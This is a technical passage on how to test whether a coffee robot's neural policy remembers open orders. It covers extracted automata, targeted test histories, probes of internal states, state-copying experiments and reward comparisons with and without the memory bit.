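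It is hard to check whether the proposed automaton matches the network, because nobody can compare them on every history and the designer has to rely on samples. If the network errs on one history in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 random histories will miss the error about 90% of the time. The extracted automaton would then describe a cleaner rule than the one the robot follows. But if a transformer makes scattered errors, a more thorough search keeps finding new ones. Each is a counterexample, so the automaton keeps gaining states that don't correspond to any understandable rule.

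An extracted automaton is therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses. If a second request does not change its state, or if it has a separate state for each of the first four orders, the designer knows which histories to test next.

### Testing the coffee robot

Total reward is a poor test of memory. In Gaon and Brafman's grid, learners without memory sometimes did better than those learning automata, because a fixed route earned the reward without requiring different actions in the same state. A better test is to check a decision that depends on the bit. The designer runs the robot along the same route twice, changing only the events along the way, and stops each run with the robot empty-handed beside the machine. The robot should brew if an order is open and wait if not.

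A few histories can distinguish the correct memory from its most likely substitutes. For each history, the table shows whether an agent with each kind of memory would treat an order as open. Wrong answers are in italics.

| History | Correct bit | Has anyone ever asked? | More requests than deliveries? | Was the latest event in the last five steps a request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request, deliver, nothing | no | *yes* | no | no |
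| request, request, deliver, nothing | no | *yes* | *yes* | no |
| deliver, request, nothing | yes | yes | *no* | yes |
| request, then nothing for 20 steps | yes | yes | yes | *no* |

**Long runs of neutral events.** The designer puts 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 empty steps between the request and the decision. A robot whose memory fades will serve people who asked recently and leave the others waiting. The designer also needs to test long gaps after a delivery, because a fading memory may drift back towards "open", and the robot then brews a cup when no request is open. Filling the gaps with irrelevant events, such as requests for tea, also helps, since the flip-flop task contained distracting bits. The test should also include dense histories, with a request or a delivery at almost every step, because a transformer that picks out the wrong event will occasionally serve an order twice or skip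 one, with no clear pattern.

**Longer histories.** The designer should vary length and gap separately. If the robot trained on days with three orders, it should be tested on days with 30 at the same pace. A network that has learned "first order, second order, third order" will handle the first few correctly, then either ignore every order or brew at every opportunity. The designer can also present the same final 50 steps at the start of a day and after 5,000 earlier steps. If those 50 steps include a request or a delivery, the earlier steps should not affect the decision. If they do, the network may be relying on the step number.

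**Reordered events.** A request followed by a delivery contains the same events as a delivery followed by a request, but the two sequences should lead to different decisions. A network that averages over the past without regard to order treats them alike. Requests and deliveries usually alternate, so a robot using such a network may seem competent until someone makes two requests in a row.

**The bit inside the network.** The designer can record the network's internal numbers on many histories and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the monitor's bit from them. The designer should then test the probe on longer histories than those it was trained on. If its accuracy falls as the gap grows, the network is losing the information. If the probe predicts the bit correctly while the robot makes the wrong decision, the network has the information but the policy does not use it properly.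 For a transformer, the designer should probe the vector at the current step in every layer, because the network may recompute the bit at each step.

A successful probe does not prove that the bit affects the robot's behaviour. To test whether it does, the designer can copy the internal state from a run with an open order into a run without one. If the robot then starts to brew, the copied state stores the memory of the order.

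Gaon and Brafman compared learners that received the correct automaton, learned one, or had none. A neural policy can be tested in the same way, by comparing its performance when the memory bit is shown and when it is withheld. In the first coffee example, with a request in 40% of rounds and a penalty of 0.5 per cup, memory raised the robot's average from 0 to 0.2 per round. A robot that has to remember for itself and misjudges a share e of the rounds averages 0.2 − 0.5e. An average of 0.15 therefore means that it is wrong in about one round in ten, and at 40% errors it does no better than a robot without memory.

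If even the robot that sees the bit stays near 0, memory is not the problem. The robot probably hasn't learned to make a delivery, or the detector is reporting the wrong events. If the robot without the bit reaches 0.2, the designer should still check where it keeps the information. It might put an empty cup on the coffee machine after each request as a reminder, which would fail if somebody removed the cup.
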